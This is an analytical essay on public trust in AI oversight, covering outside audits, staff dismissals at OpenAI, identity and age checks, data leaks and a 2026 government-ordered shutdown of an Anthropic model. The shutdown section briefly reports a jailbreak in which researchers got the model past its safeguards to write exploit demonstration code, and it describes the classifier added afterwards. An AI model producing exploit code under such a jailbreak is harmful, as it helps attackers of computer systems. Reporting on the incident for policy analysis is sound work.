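Both proposals would have private auditors working under public rules. They differ mainly over who should carry out the most sensitive tests of a model. For these tests, public bodies seem better suited to finding faults, because a government tester doesn't depend on the developer for its next contract and can more easily handle national secrets. But a government may struggle to hire enough people who understand the newest models.

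A government tester may reassure the public less than an independent one. In the American polls, more people wanted independent experts to test AI than wanted the government to do it. Stein and colleagues describe an arrangement, similar to the one tested in Gujarat, in which a public body appoints outside auditors. This could prevent developers from choosing their own auditors and still give people who distrust officials a report from someone outside government.

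### The dismissals at OpenAI

Auditors also depend on the developer's staff, who know which records auditors should request and which past problems the company has avoided discussing. In October 2026, a dispute at OpenAI raised doubts about how freely such staff can talk.

On 1 October, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three members of its safety team. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical point of contact for METR. A week later, the three published a letter about their dismissals.

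In *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, Forlini (2026) describes the reasons the fired safety team members say they were given. Korbak says OpenAI told him, but did not put in writing, that it fired him for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says the company accused her of opening an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and that its IT staff failed to remove it when she asked.

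Balesni says the company told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking its intellectual property. He denies sharing any, and NPR quotes him as calling the dismissals "pretextual". The letter says the three fear that OpenAI will use their dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors much less access. It also says current employees are now afraid to speak up.

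OpenAI says all three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told NPR that each did so more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. According to ABC News, the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". One of its research leaders wrote in an internal memo that OpenAI strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations, and the company says it is still committed to bringing in outside evaluators. OpenAI has not published details of what the three allegedly did. METR declined to comment.

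Outsiders can't tell from these statements whether the three researchers are right that OpenAI punished people for helping an auditor, or whether OpenAI is right that it enforced rules any company with dangerous secrets needs. OpenAI's remaining staff can't see the evidence either, so they may become more guarded with auditors whichever account is true. An engineer who isn't sure why OpenAI dismissed Korbak may answer METR's next question as briefly as possible.

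This would make audits worse at finding faults, however much the public trusted the auditor. A developer and its auditor could reduce the problem by agreeing in writing, before the audit starts, what staff may tell the auditor and how. The agreement would give some protection to employees who followed it and make clear to the others that they had broken it. The auditor could also have the right to interview staff without their managers present. If the developer dismissed one of the auditor's contacts, it could be required to explain the decision to the body that oversees auditors, which could look at the evidence in private.

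The dispute may also affect whether people believe the next audit of OpenAI. Someone who accepts Korbak's account has reason to wonder whether staff would have told METR something different if they hadn't been worried about their jobs.

### What makes people believe an audit

Several experiments have tested what makes an audit convincing. In a survey experiment with 3,002 people, respondents rewarded companies for having their AI audited, but they valued internal audits less than audits by outsiders.

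An audit can find faults in a developer's systems and reassure people who distrust the developer. That reassurance gives developers a reason to invite outside auditors even if no law requires it. If people stopped believing audits, a developer would gain little by paying for one voluntarily, and auditors would have fewer chances to find faults. If the law made audits compulsory, developers would need them whatever their customers thought, so auditors could still look for faults.

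Research on election audits, in which officials or contractors recount a sample of votes, offers more detailed evidence about whether people believe audit results. Election audits resemble AI audits in that most people can't check the result themselves and many distrust the organisation being audited. Jaffe, Loffredo and colleagues ran several experiments on 2,000 Americans for *What Effect do Audits Have on Voter Confidence?* (2023).

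In one experiment, all participants read about a presidential election that the Democrat had won. Some also read that an audit had confirmed the winner, but this alone did not make them more confident in the result. Others read that the audit had confirmed the winner and changed the vote count by either 0.02% or 1%. Both of these groups were slightly more confident that the right candidate had won than participants who read nothing about an audit. A precise figure may have made the audit seem more real, even when it revealed mistakes in the count.

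The researchers then ran a conjoint experiment, in which people chose which of two counties had the more reliable result. The audits in the two counties differed at random:

| Feature of the audit | Effect on confidence |
|---|---|
| Availability of the results | The largest effect. Publishing them raised confidence, and keeping them from the public lowered it |
| Share of votes checked | Confidence was higher with 10% than with 1% |
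| Who did the audit | An outside contractor raised confidence. State or local officials made no clear difference |
| Errors found (0, 10 or 100 votes) | No consistent effect |

On the whole, people cared more about how the audit was done than about how many errors it found. This suggests that AI auditors can report small faults without destroying confidence in the system. But the errors in these experiments were never large enough to change who won the election. Finding that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice is more like finding an error that did change the winner, and an auditor who reports it should expect confidence to fall.

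Publishing audit results is harder for AI than for elections. Counties can publish a vote count without helping anyone to cheat, but an AI auditor may have to withhold the details that would convince a sceptic because they could also help an attacker. A redacted summary is still better than publishing nothing, since Jaffe and colleagues found that even giving the results only to the media raised confidence. An auditor could do more by publishing everything that wouldn't help an attacker, including what it asked to see and what the developer refused to show it.

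An outside auditor doesn't convince everyone. Republicans and independents preferred outside contractors, but Democrats trusted them less. Jaffe and colleagues attribute this difference to reviews of the 2020 election in Arizona and Wisconsin, where Republican politicians hired outsiders whom Democrats attacked as partisan. Democrats might react the same way if a Republican administration picked an AI developer's auditor, and Republicans could do so under a Democratic one. Gujarat's random assignment would help here too, because it would prevent the government as well as the company from choosing a friendly auditor.

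### Labels and undeserved trust

Few people will read an audit report, however good it is. A label on the product is much easier to understand. *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) tested such labels in three experiments with 128, 232 and 846 people. In the first two, people imagined applying for a job at a company that used an AI system called MyJob to decide whom to interview. Some saw a label certifying MyJob as "trustworthy AI".

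The label increased people's trust in MyJob and their willingness to use it. In the second experiment, a label that listed seven requirements for trustworthy AI increased trust more than a plain one did. Most participants in these two experiments were young and were recruited through the researchers' social media and direct messages, so their answers may not be typical.

The third experiment used a British sample chosen to match the population by age, sex and ethnicity, and found smaller effects. Each person rated two AI systems. For half of them, one of the systems had a label. The other half saw no labels:

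| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | People who saw a label on system A | People who saw no label |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the competence of system A | 5.06 | 4.27 |
| Willingness to use system A | 4.04 | 3.40 |
| Trust in the competence of system B, which never had a label | 3.92 | 4.21 |
| Willingness to use system B | 3.03 | 3.32 |

A label on one system therefore made people think slightly worse of the other. This could push developers to seek certification, but it would also hurt a small company with a safe product that was waiting for its audit. The effect might be weaker in real life, since the researchers told people that system B had no label, and most companies don't advertise what their products lack.

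De Almeida and colleagues invented all of these systems, so no auditor had examined any of them. People read that a panel of experts had checked the labelled system and reasonably took this into account, but they would have read the same words if the experts had been careless or corrupt. The label also raised trust about as much for systems that judged job and university applications as for those that recommended music and television series, although people recognised that judging applications mattered more.

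The old audits in Gujarat show how misleading such a label could be. If every plant whose auditor found it within the limit for particulate matter had received a green sticker, 93 out of 100 plants would have had one, and at least 52 of those 93 would have been breaking the limit.

A bad label does the most harm when it replaces other checks. Brundage and colleagues see it as an advantage of audits that buyers would no longer have to evaluate AI systems on their own, which is true if the audits are good. Suppose that ten of the AI systems on sale to a hospital are unsafe, and that the hospital's own trial would catch half of them. A good audit catches 80% of unsafe systems, and a bad one catches 20%. With these invented numbers, and assuming that the audit and the trial don't tend to miss the same systems, this is how many unsafe systems get through:

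| | Hospital runs its own trial | Hospital skips its own trial |
|---|---|---|
| No audit | 5 | 10 |
| Good audit | 1 | 2 |
| Bad audit | 4 | 8 |

If the hospital believes a bad audit and skips its trial, eight unsafe systems get through, compared with five if there were no audit. If it distrusts the audit and still runs its trial, only four get through. When the audit is good, the only harm from distrust is the cost of a trial the hospital may not have needed. So a government that wants people to believe audits should first make sure the audits are good.

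Audit labels should also expire. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks because developers keep changing their systems. They want a conclusion to lapse automatically once its assumptions no longer hold. A label on a website, unlike one printed on a box, could disappear at the same time.

Repeating some of each auditor's tests, as in Gujarat, would also produce evidence that ordinary buyers could use. A regulator could publish how often the repeat tests contradicted each auditor's results. A hospital manager who didn't understand the tests could still see that one auditor was wrong in one check out of fifty and another in one out of three.

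## Identity verification

Unlike an audit, which the public only has to believe, an identity check requires users to give their passports to the developer or a contractor it has chosen. Anyone who expects the developer to be careless therefore has an obvious reason to refuse.

Developers check users for several purposes, which require different amounts of information. To enforce an age limit, a developer needs to know only whether a user is over 18. To reserve hacking abilities for people who defend computer systems, it needs some evidence of a user's occupation. Tracing a crime to the user who committed it requires someone to know that user's name.

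### From the request to the appeal

Anthropic's identity check works roughly like this:

1. Anthropic asks a user to verify. According to Anthropic, this can happen when they try to use certain capabilities, during routine checks on the platform, or for other safety and compliance reasons.
2. The user photographs their ID, and sometimes their face, for the contractor Persona. A scan or a digital driving licence won't do.
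3. Persona stores the images under rules that Anthropic sets.
4. If the check fails, the user can try again, for example in better light, and then ask Anthropic for help. If Anthropic bans the account, the user can appeal.

The data can include a facial geometry template, which is a set of measurements of the face. Constantin (2026) notes in *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* that this may count as biometric information under state privacy laws.

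Checks that establish only a user's age can give the developer much less:

| | OpenAI's age check | Anthropic's age check | Anthropic's identity check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor | Persona | Yoti | Persona |
| What the user provides | A live selfie, an ID document or both, depending on the country | A selfie, an ID document, or proof of being over 18 from Yoti's app | A physical photo ID, and sometimes a live selfie |
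| What the developer receives | A date of birth or an estimated age | Pass or fail | Access to the records when it needs them |
| When the contractor deletes the images | Within seven days | As soon as it has checked the age | The help page gives no number of days |

### OpenAI's age checks

OpenAI began predicting users' ages in January 2026, as Panzer reported in *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users* (2026). Most adults never have to show a document, because OpenAI asks for one only if it has misjudged their age or if local law requires a check. The teenage version limits material such as graphic violence and sexual roleplay, but adults can still use it for most work, so they lose little by refusing to show a document.

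OpenAI also lets users cover the number on their ID before they photograph it. Once someone has verified their age, the company stops running age prediction on their account. Someone who would rather show the company a driving licence than have it study their habits might therefore choose to verify.

OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my age?* explains that users in some locations must verify their age before they can continue, and gives Italy as an example of where OpenAI uses Persona. If OpenAI has set a deadline for verifying, a user in Italy who distrusts Persona can't accept the teenage version instead of verifying.

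### Anthropic's policy and its critics

Anthropic introduced limited identity checks in April 2026 and added them to a new privacy policy that took effect on 8 July. *Updates to our Privacy Policy* states that the policy covers only the Free, Pro and Max plans, so it doesn't apply to companies using Claude under a commercial contract. PPC Land dates the announcement to 8 June, four days before the US government's shutdown order, so the policy wasn't a response to the order.

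It is unclear how many people the checks affect. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reports that Anthropic spokesperson Michael Aciman said the checks applied only to a small subset of users whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned. The aim was to let them appeal instead of losing their accounts outright. But the help page also mentions routine checks and access to certain capabilities, which could cover many people who have done nothing suspicious.

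Many of the complaints were about Persona. Founders Fund, a venture capital firm that Peter Thiel co-founded, has invested in both Persona and Anthropic. Thiel also co-founded Palantir, whose customers include American defence and immigration agencies, and some users feared their passports would reach people who would misuse them. Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback* quotes an earlier reply from Persona's chief operating officer, Christie Kim, who said Thiel "is not on our board, does not advise us" and has no role in the company's decisions.

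The same article quotes a Reddit thread's AI-written summary, which described the community as "overwhelmingly against" the policy. Reddit threads can't measure how many users refused to verify, because users who didn't mind the policy had little reason to post, and some who complained may have verified anyway.

Anthropic promises not to train models on identity data or share it for marketing. It may still disclose the data in response to valid legal demands, so a user who fears the government has to trust the courts as well as the company.

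### Suspended accounts

In October 2026, several Claude users complained that Anthropic had suspended them immediately after they uploaded a Russian passport. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) describes a Russian citizen who had paid for a subscription two days earlier and lived in New Zealand, where Anthropic offers its services. Users in Georgia and Armenia reported similar problems. One person appealed without success and could only export their old conversations.

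Anthropic restricts its services by country, but its published policy doesn't mention citizenship. One user in Georgia posted what appeared to be a letter from the company. It said that Anthropic's systems had detected "a large number of signals" of violations and that staff had reviewed them, but it did not identify the violations. Anthropic had not commented when Meduza published the story, and Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) found no independently verified evidence that nationality alone caused the suspensions. Anthropic may have asked these users for documents because it already suspected their accounts.

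Even if Persona's security is perfect, a Russian abroad who reads these complaints still has a sensible reason to refuse a check, because the developer could read the passport correctly and use it against them.

Anthropic could have reduced this fear by explaining its decisions. In June, it listed four possible reasons for a ban after verification, including opening an account from an unsupported location and being under 18. By August, the only examples its help page gave of the "variety of reasons" for a ban were repeated violations of Anthropic's policies or terms. Fair procedures, in Tyler's sense, let people give their side, which is hard for users to do in an appeal if they don't know what they are accused of.

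### The missing refusal rates

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes how many users it asks for documents, how many complete the check, or how many cancel instead. The closest figures are for bans. Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025. Banned users filed 52,000 appeals, about 3.6% of the number of bans, and Anthropic reversed 1,700 decisions, about 3.3% of the number of appeals. The equivalent figures for the first half of the year were 5.1% and 2.9% (Anthropic, 2025).

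These figures include every kind of ban and end before the identity checks began. The low appeal rate also doesn't mean that users who didn't appeal accepted the decision. Many may have been spammers who opened another account, and some honest users may have thought an appeal was hopeless.

A developer could settle much of this by publishing how many people reach each stage of a check, from the first request to the final appeal. If 100,000 people received a request and 60,000 completed it, the other 40,000 would include refusals, technical failures and criminals who gave up. Asking a random sample of them why they stopped would help separate these groups.

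### Age checks in Britain

Some of the best evidence of how people respond to verification comes from British pornography sites. On 25 July 2025, the Online Safety Act began requiring them to use effective age checks, such as a face scan or an ID document. Many people don't trust these sites with their names and would be embarrassed by a leak, so the checks are a hard test of whether users cooperate.

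Many people tried to get around the checks. A virtual private network (VPN) sends someone's internet traffic through another computer, which can make them appear to be in another country. Ofcom, the British regulator, found that daily VPN users rose from about 650,000 before the checks to a peak of over 1.4 million in mid-August, then fell to about 900,000 by November. The web analytics company Similarweb estimated that British traffic to Pornhub fell by 47% in about two weeks. Some sites that ignored the law gained visitors.

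The age verification industry's trade body reported about five million extra checks a day in the first week. Many people cooperated, even with companies they had little reason to trust.

The fall in Pornhub's traffic also overstates refusal. Similarweb would have counted many people who used a VPN as visitors from abroad, and some of the lost visitors were children, whom the law was supposed to keep out. The rise in VPN use is a poor measure too, because people use VPNs for many purposes and may use one on some days but not others.

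A VPN helps only against a check that depends on location. It might let someone in Italy avoid a check that OpenAI requires only there, but it wouldn't stop OpenAI from estimating their age from their conversations. Using a VPN with Claude could get a person blocked, since Meduza mentions reports that Anthropic had blocked people who used VPNs to reach it from unsupported countries.

### Leaks

In October 2025, the chat platform Discord said that hackers had broken into a contractor it used for customer support. SecurityWeek's *Discord Says 70,000 Users Had IDs Exposed in Recent Data Breach* reports that photos of about 70,000 users' government IDs may have been exposed, while the hackers claimed to have over two million such photos. The contractor had used the photos to review appeals about users' ages.

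The leak therefore affected people who were trying to correct a mistake about their age. Appeals make identity checks fairer, but they also create a second collection of documents, which may be held by customer support staff instead of a specialist in identity checks. A user deciding whether to trust OpenAI's or Anthropic's check needs to know who handles appeals as well as who takes the first photo.

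Deleting documents quickly limits the damage from a breach. If 10,000 people a day upload an ID, a contractor that deletes each one after seven days holds about 70,000 at a time, while one that keeps them for a year holds 3.65 million.

In February 2026, researchers found 2,456 of Persona's files, containing code for its website, open to anyone on the internet. According to Malwarebytes' *Age verification vendor Persona left frontend exposed, researchers say*, the files showed that Persona's software could perform 269 kinds of check, including comparing faces with watchlists. Gioino (2026) reports that Discord, which had also used Persona, was criticized as a result.

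According to Persona's account in *Post-incident review* (Harris, 2026), the exposure affected no customer data, and the company disabled the site within an hour of learning about it. The files showed what the software could do but not which checks OpenAI or Anthropic had ordered. A user who thought they were only proving their age could still reasonably want to know whether Persona had also compared their face with a watchlist. Developers could answer by publishing a list of the checks they buy.

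### Lessons from contact-tracing apps

Contact-tracing apps warned people who had been near someone infected with COVID-19 and, like identity checks, mainly protected others.

People were much keener on Covid contact-tracing apps in surveys than in practice. Altmann and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 people in France, Germany, Italy, Britain and the United States in spring 2020, before most of the apps existed, and about three-quarters said they would probably or definitely install one. France, a country of 67 million people, recorded fewer than three million downloads of its first app, StopCovid, in more than four months. In England and Wales, about 28% of the population regularly used the National Health Service's contact-tracing app by the end of the year. Polls in which most people say they would verify their identity could overstate the number who would do so by just as much.

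Governments argued about where to keep the data. A central system sends records of people's contacts to a server that the authorities control, while a decentralised one keeps them on each phone, so there is no large collection to steal or misuse. Privacy experts mostly preferred the decentralised design. Storage design alone does not seem to explain why the decentralised NHS app did better than France's centralised StopCovid. France relaunched its app in October 2020, still with central storage, and it passed ten million downloads within a few months.

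In a British conjoint experiment by Horvath, Banducci and James, respondents preferred a central NHS system to a decentralised one. Reminding some of them beforehand about the danger of data theft made no significant difference. The researchers suggest that trust in the NHS eased people's worries about privacy. If so, people can care more about who holds the data than about how safely the system is designed, and a developer they distrust can't count on a safer design to win them over.

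Singapore's experience shows why people might be wary of promises about how their data will be used. Ministers said the government would use data from its TraceTogether app only for contact tracing. In January 2021, the government disclosed that police could also obtain the data for criminal investigations, and had done so in a murder case. By then, nearly 80% of residents already had the app or a small device that did the same job, partly because the government had announced that people would need one or the other to enter many public places.

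Rewards can also overcome reluctance. Munzert and colleagues used phone tracking data to measure whether people in Germany used the official app. Videos explaining its benefits had very little effect, but small payments greatly increased its use.

### Checks that users ask for

AI developers can offer verified users access to restricted abilities, which is more valuable than a small payment. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lets security professionals use Claude for tasks it normally refuses, such as analysing malicious software. An individual can apply for the lowest tier with a photo ID and a description of their work, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Only organisations can apply for the higher tiers. The highest tier covers tests on systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews applications for it with the US government, so distrust of the government could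 discourage some companies from applying.

OpenAI runs a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, individual members must pass a government ID check through Persona. Since September 2026 they have also needed a passkey stored on a physical device, which makes verified accounts harder for criminals to take over. Members who don't want the device can still use ChatGPT with standard access.

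People who want these abilities have a strong reason to cooperate with identity checks. In the thread *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification* on OpenAI's user forum, one user described cancelling a ChatGPT subscription because verification kept failing, then moving to Claude after passing Anthropic's check. This user was willing to be verified, but a few forum posts can't show what security researchers do in general.

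### Leaving for another model

Users who refuse an identity check can move to a competitor or to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Developers cannot check the identity of people who run a model on their own machines. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that, on 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The largest open-weight models need expensive computers, but people can rent these or pay a company to run the model for them.

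A check will therefore drive away some honest but cautious users along with the criminals it is meant to stop. Suppose that a developer has a million users, of whom 1,000 are criminals. It can check everyone, or only 10,000 accounts that its systems have flagged, which include 500 of the criminals. Suppose also that 80% of the criminals leave when asked for ID, and the rest get through with their own or someone else's. With these invented numbers, the losses are:

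| Who must verify | Honest users lost if 20% refuse | Honest users lost if 40% refuse | Criminals who leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 199,800 | 399,600 | 800 |
| Flagged accounts only | 1,900 | 3,800 | 400 |

If distrust doubles the share of honest users who refuse to verify their identity, no more criminals get through, but the developer loses more customers and may drop the check to keep them. Checking only flagged accounts avoids most of this loss but misses half the criminals. Checking people only when they ask for a dangerous ability could work better, because most honest users would never need to verify and a criminal who wanted that ability couldn't avoid the check.

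The criminals who leave can still do harm with another model. If a suitable open-weight model appears three months later, the check has delayed them by three months. The delay is useful if verified security researchers use it to find and fix the flaws that criminals would have exploited. It could be longer for the most dangerous abilities, since Raschka compared general performance and developers don't offer those abilities to the general public.

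Honest users who leave may end up less safe. A 15-year-old who switches to an open-weight model to avoid OpenAI's teenage version is also no longer covered by its limits on sexual roleplay and self-harm challenges. An adult who pays an unknown company to run a model may give that company the same private conversations, with weaker promises about how it will use them.

### Proving age without showing a passport

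A check doesn't have to reveal who someone is. In July 2025 the European Commission published a design for an app that proves a user is over 18 without giving their name or date of birth. A credential of this kind works in three steps:

1. An issuer that can confirm the person's age, such as a government office or bank, puts a digitally signed statement on their phone that they are over 18. Only the issuer can make the signature, but anyone can check it.
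2. A chatbot asks for proof of age.
3. The phone sends proof that it holds a valid statement, and nothing else about the person.

If the phone sent the same signed statement every time, two websites could compare their copies and see that they had the same visitor. A zero-knowledge proof prevents this by letting the phone prove mathematically that it has a valid signature without showing the signature. Each proof therefore looks different, and even the issuer can't tell who made it.

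Credentials can also prove that someone has only one account. The phone keeps a secret number and combines it with the name of the service to produce a code. A person gets the same code each time they sign up for ChatGPT, so OpenAI would notice if someone it had banned came back. That person would get an unrelated code at Claude, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could work out the secret number or match the two codes. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues proposed such "personhood credentials" in 2024 as a way to tell people from AI systems online.

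How much a credential can replace depends on the purpose of the check:

| Purpose | What the developer needs to know | Could a credential replace the passport? |
|---|---|---|
| Age limit | Whether the user is over 18 | Yes |
| Keeping out a banned user | Whether this person has had an account before | Yes, if nobody can get two credentials |
| Access to hacking abilities | Whether the user does legitimate security work | Partly, if an employer or professional body vouches for them |
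| Tracing a crime | Who the user is | Only if someone else keeps the name and can reveal it |

Anthropic already accepts something similar for age, through Yoti's app, but not for identity.

Users would still have to trust the issuer, the app's makers and the developer. The issuer must check documents properly and refuse to give anyone a second credential. The app's makers must not secretly record where people use it, which independent experts could check if the code were public. The developer must not identify users in other ways, though it has many opportunities to do so, because people pay by card and tell the chatbot about their jobs, towns and illnesses. A teenager could also pass the check by borrowing an older brother's phone, though asking for the brother's face or fingerprint each time would help.

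To allow crimes to be traced, the issuer could keep a sealed link between each code and a name, and open it only on a court order. Users would then need to trust the issuer and the court not to open it for other reasons. Singapore, for example, used its contact-tracing data for purposes other than contact tracing.

Few people could check the mathematics, and the British experiment suggests that many would decide whether to trust the system based on who runs it. Although many Americans distrust their government, it could still be a suitable issuer of age credentials as long as it can't see where people use them. It already knows the date of birth of everyone it has given a passport, so those people would tell it nothing new about their age by getting a credential.

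## Emergency shutdown

The US government's order of 12 June 2026 was meant only to keep foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models, but the company had no quick way to check nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. Distrust can't stop a shutdown that needs nobody's cooperation, but it can affect whether a government keeps the power to order one and which models people turn to when theirs are shut down.

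### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a few organisations, for defending computer systems.

The order followed a report of a jailbreak, a way of getting a model past its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities, and it wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. PBS reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with White House officials on the day of the order. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so officials had some reason to take its warning seriously.

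The order required Anthropic to get an export licence before giving any foreign national access, including its own foreign employees. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* mentions reports that the company had as little as ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) describes a lawsuit by a company in San Jose, California, that makes software for lawyers using Anthropic's models. Some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. In its complaint, the company called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". The shutdown order was meant to reduce danger, but it also cut off the UK AI Security Institute, one of the main bodies that look for such danger, while it was testing the models.

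The loss was probably milder for most customers. Fable 5 was three days old, and they could go back to whatever they had used the week before. A company that had spent a year building its products around a model would lose far more, so the June case is a weak test of how much disruption customers will tolerate.

The government eased the restrictions in stages. On 26 June it let approved American organisations use Mythos 5 again, but Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that the restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 on 1 July. According to Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026), Anthropic promised in return to search for security risks and deal with them, to tell the government about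 malicious activity, and to help draw up standards for later models.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The company says it blocks the reported technique over 99% of the time but flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. Users therefore got back a slightly more restrictive model, on terms the government and the company had negotiated in private.

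### How an order about foreigners affected everyone

Anthropic could switch Fable 5 off at once because the model ran on computers that the company or its cloud providers controlled. Excluding only foreigners was harder because Anthropic asks only some users for identification.

Even checking passports might not have shown whom the order covered. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the order's definition of a foreign national excluded lawful residents of the United States. A French engineer with a green card could legally have kept using Fable 5, but a passport check would have blocked her.

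If Anthropic had already known every user's nationality, most of its American customers would have noticed nothing. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises AI developers and their customers to evaluate whether they need nationality controls. A single emergency order can therefore create pressure for permanent identity checks, which depend much more on users' cooperation than a shutdown does.

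A digital credential could prove that someone was an American citizen or resident without giving their name. But a government may more readily impose a ban that affects only foreigners, because they can't vote against the government.

### Two accounts of the danger

The government told the public little about its reasons. Its letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, cited a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia but did not explain what those users might do with the models.

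In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) describes what each side said. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the jailbreak had revealed only a few minor vulnerabilities, which were already known and could be found by other public models. It later reported that every other model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code as Fable 5. According to the Atlantic Council, more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders supported Anthropic in an open letter.

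People who distrusted the Trump administration could instead attribute the June order to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, and the two sides were still in court. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities.

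In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, defended the order before a House committee, saying that it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). He confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order, and said that assessing models was the job of the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. But according to Anthropic, researchers from the centre tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both statements could be true, since strong safeguards can still have a dangerous gap, but outsiders can't judge without seeing what the centre found.

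Lawyers also doubted that the department had the power to issue the order. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet was not an export. An unexplained letter that uses an old power in a new way is likely to seem less legitimate to the people it affects.

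### Polls on who should decide

Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports a survey of 1,690 American adults, conducted from 18 to 29 June while Fable 5 was unavailable. The survey had no question about the order itself. Thirty percent of respondents trusted the government more than Anthropic to judge whether AI models are safe, 14% trusted Anthropic more, and the rest favoured neither.

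Even so, 49% wanted the government to have the final say when it disagrees with AI companies about safety, while 15% wanted the companies to have it. So at least 19% of respondents wanted the government to have the final say even though they didn't trust its judgement more than Anthropic's. A government can apparently have some legitimacy in deciding on a shutdown even among people who doubt that it knows best.

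Americans were more divided about the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Morning Consult's *Bipartisan Public Demands Human Control of AI, Opposes Warrantless Surveillance* (2026) reports a poll of 1,976 adults on 25 February, when the Pentagon was threatening the company. More than half of the adults had heard little or nothing about the dispute. Among those aware of it, 50% thought penalising Anthropic was government overreach and 35% thought it was necessary for national security. The memo also gives figures of 47% and 29%, but doesn't state whom they cover.

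| | All adults | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| February: penalising Anthropic is overreach (only those aware of the dispute) | 50% | 57% | 39% |
| February: oppose using emergency laws to make AI companies comply | 45% | 57% | 29% |
| June: government should have the final say over AI companies on safety | 49% | 53% | 52% |
| June: government should be able to block the release of an AI system found to pose a risk | 81% | 83% | 80% |

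Democrats and Republicans disagreed about one fight between the Trump administration and a company, but agreed about the government's powers in general. The February dispute also differed from the one in June because the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to loosen its safeguards, whereas in June the government thought they were too weak. Someone could therefore consistently oppose the first demand and support the second.

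The 81% figure, the British poll on halting harmful AI tools and Just Capital's poll on slowing development are poor guides to how people would react if a model they already use were shut down over an uncertain danger.

### Protests over GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. People had been using GPT-4o there for over a year, and many protested. Some had built their work around it, and others missed its warmth or thought of it as a friend. OpenAI brought it back for paying customers within days.

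In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. People protested again, but this time OpenAI went ahead. The two weeks' notice may have made the withdrawal easier, though GPT-4o also had far fewer users by then.

These were business decisions, so they don't show how users would weigh losing a model against a serious danger. But the first protest made OpenAI reverse its decision within days, and it arose more from attachment to the product than from distrust of the company. A developer that voluntarily suspends a popular model on uncertain evidence would face the same pressure to bring it back early. Customers have much less leverage over a government order. Legion's lawsuit was still at an early stage when the government lifted the controls.

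A developer can't give two weeks' notice of an emergency shutdown, but it can tell customers in advance which older model will take over. Anthropic already uses a fallback model on a small scale, sending requests blocked by Fable 5's classifiers to Opus 4.8.

### Power cuts by a distrusted utility

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) has repeatedly shut off power to Californians, many of whom had good reason to distrust the company. Its power lines started the 2018 Camp Fire, which killed 85 people, and it later pleaded guilty to involuntary manslaughter. In October 2019, when forecasters expected strong, dry winds, PG&E cut power to more than 700,000 homes and businesses to keep its lines from starting another fire. Its website crashed, and some customers got no warning.

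People were furious, and many suspected that PG&E was cutting their power because it had failed to maintain its equipment. But they could not stop the company, which continued to use preventive cuts in later years. Public distrust mainly affected the conditions under which PG&E could make them.

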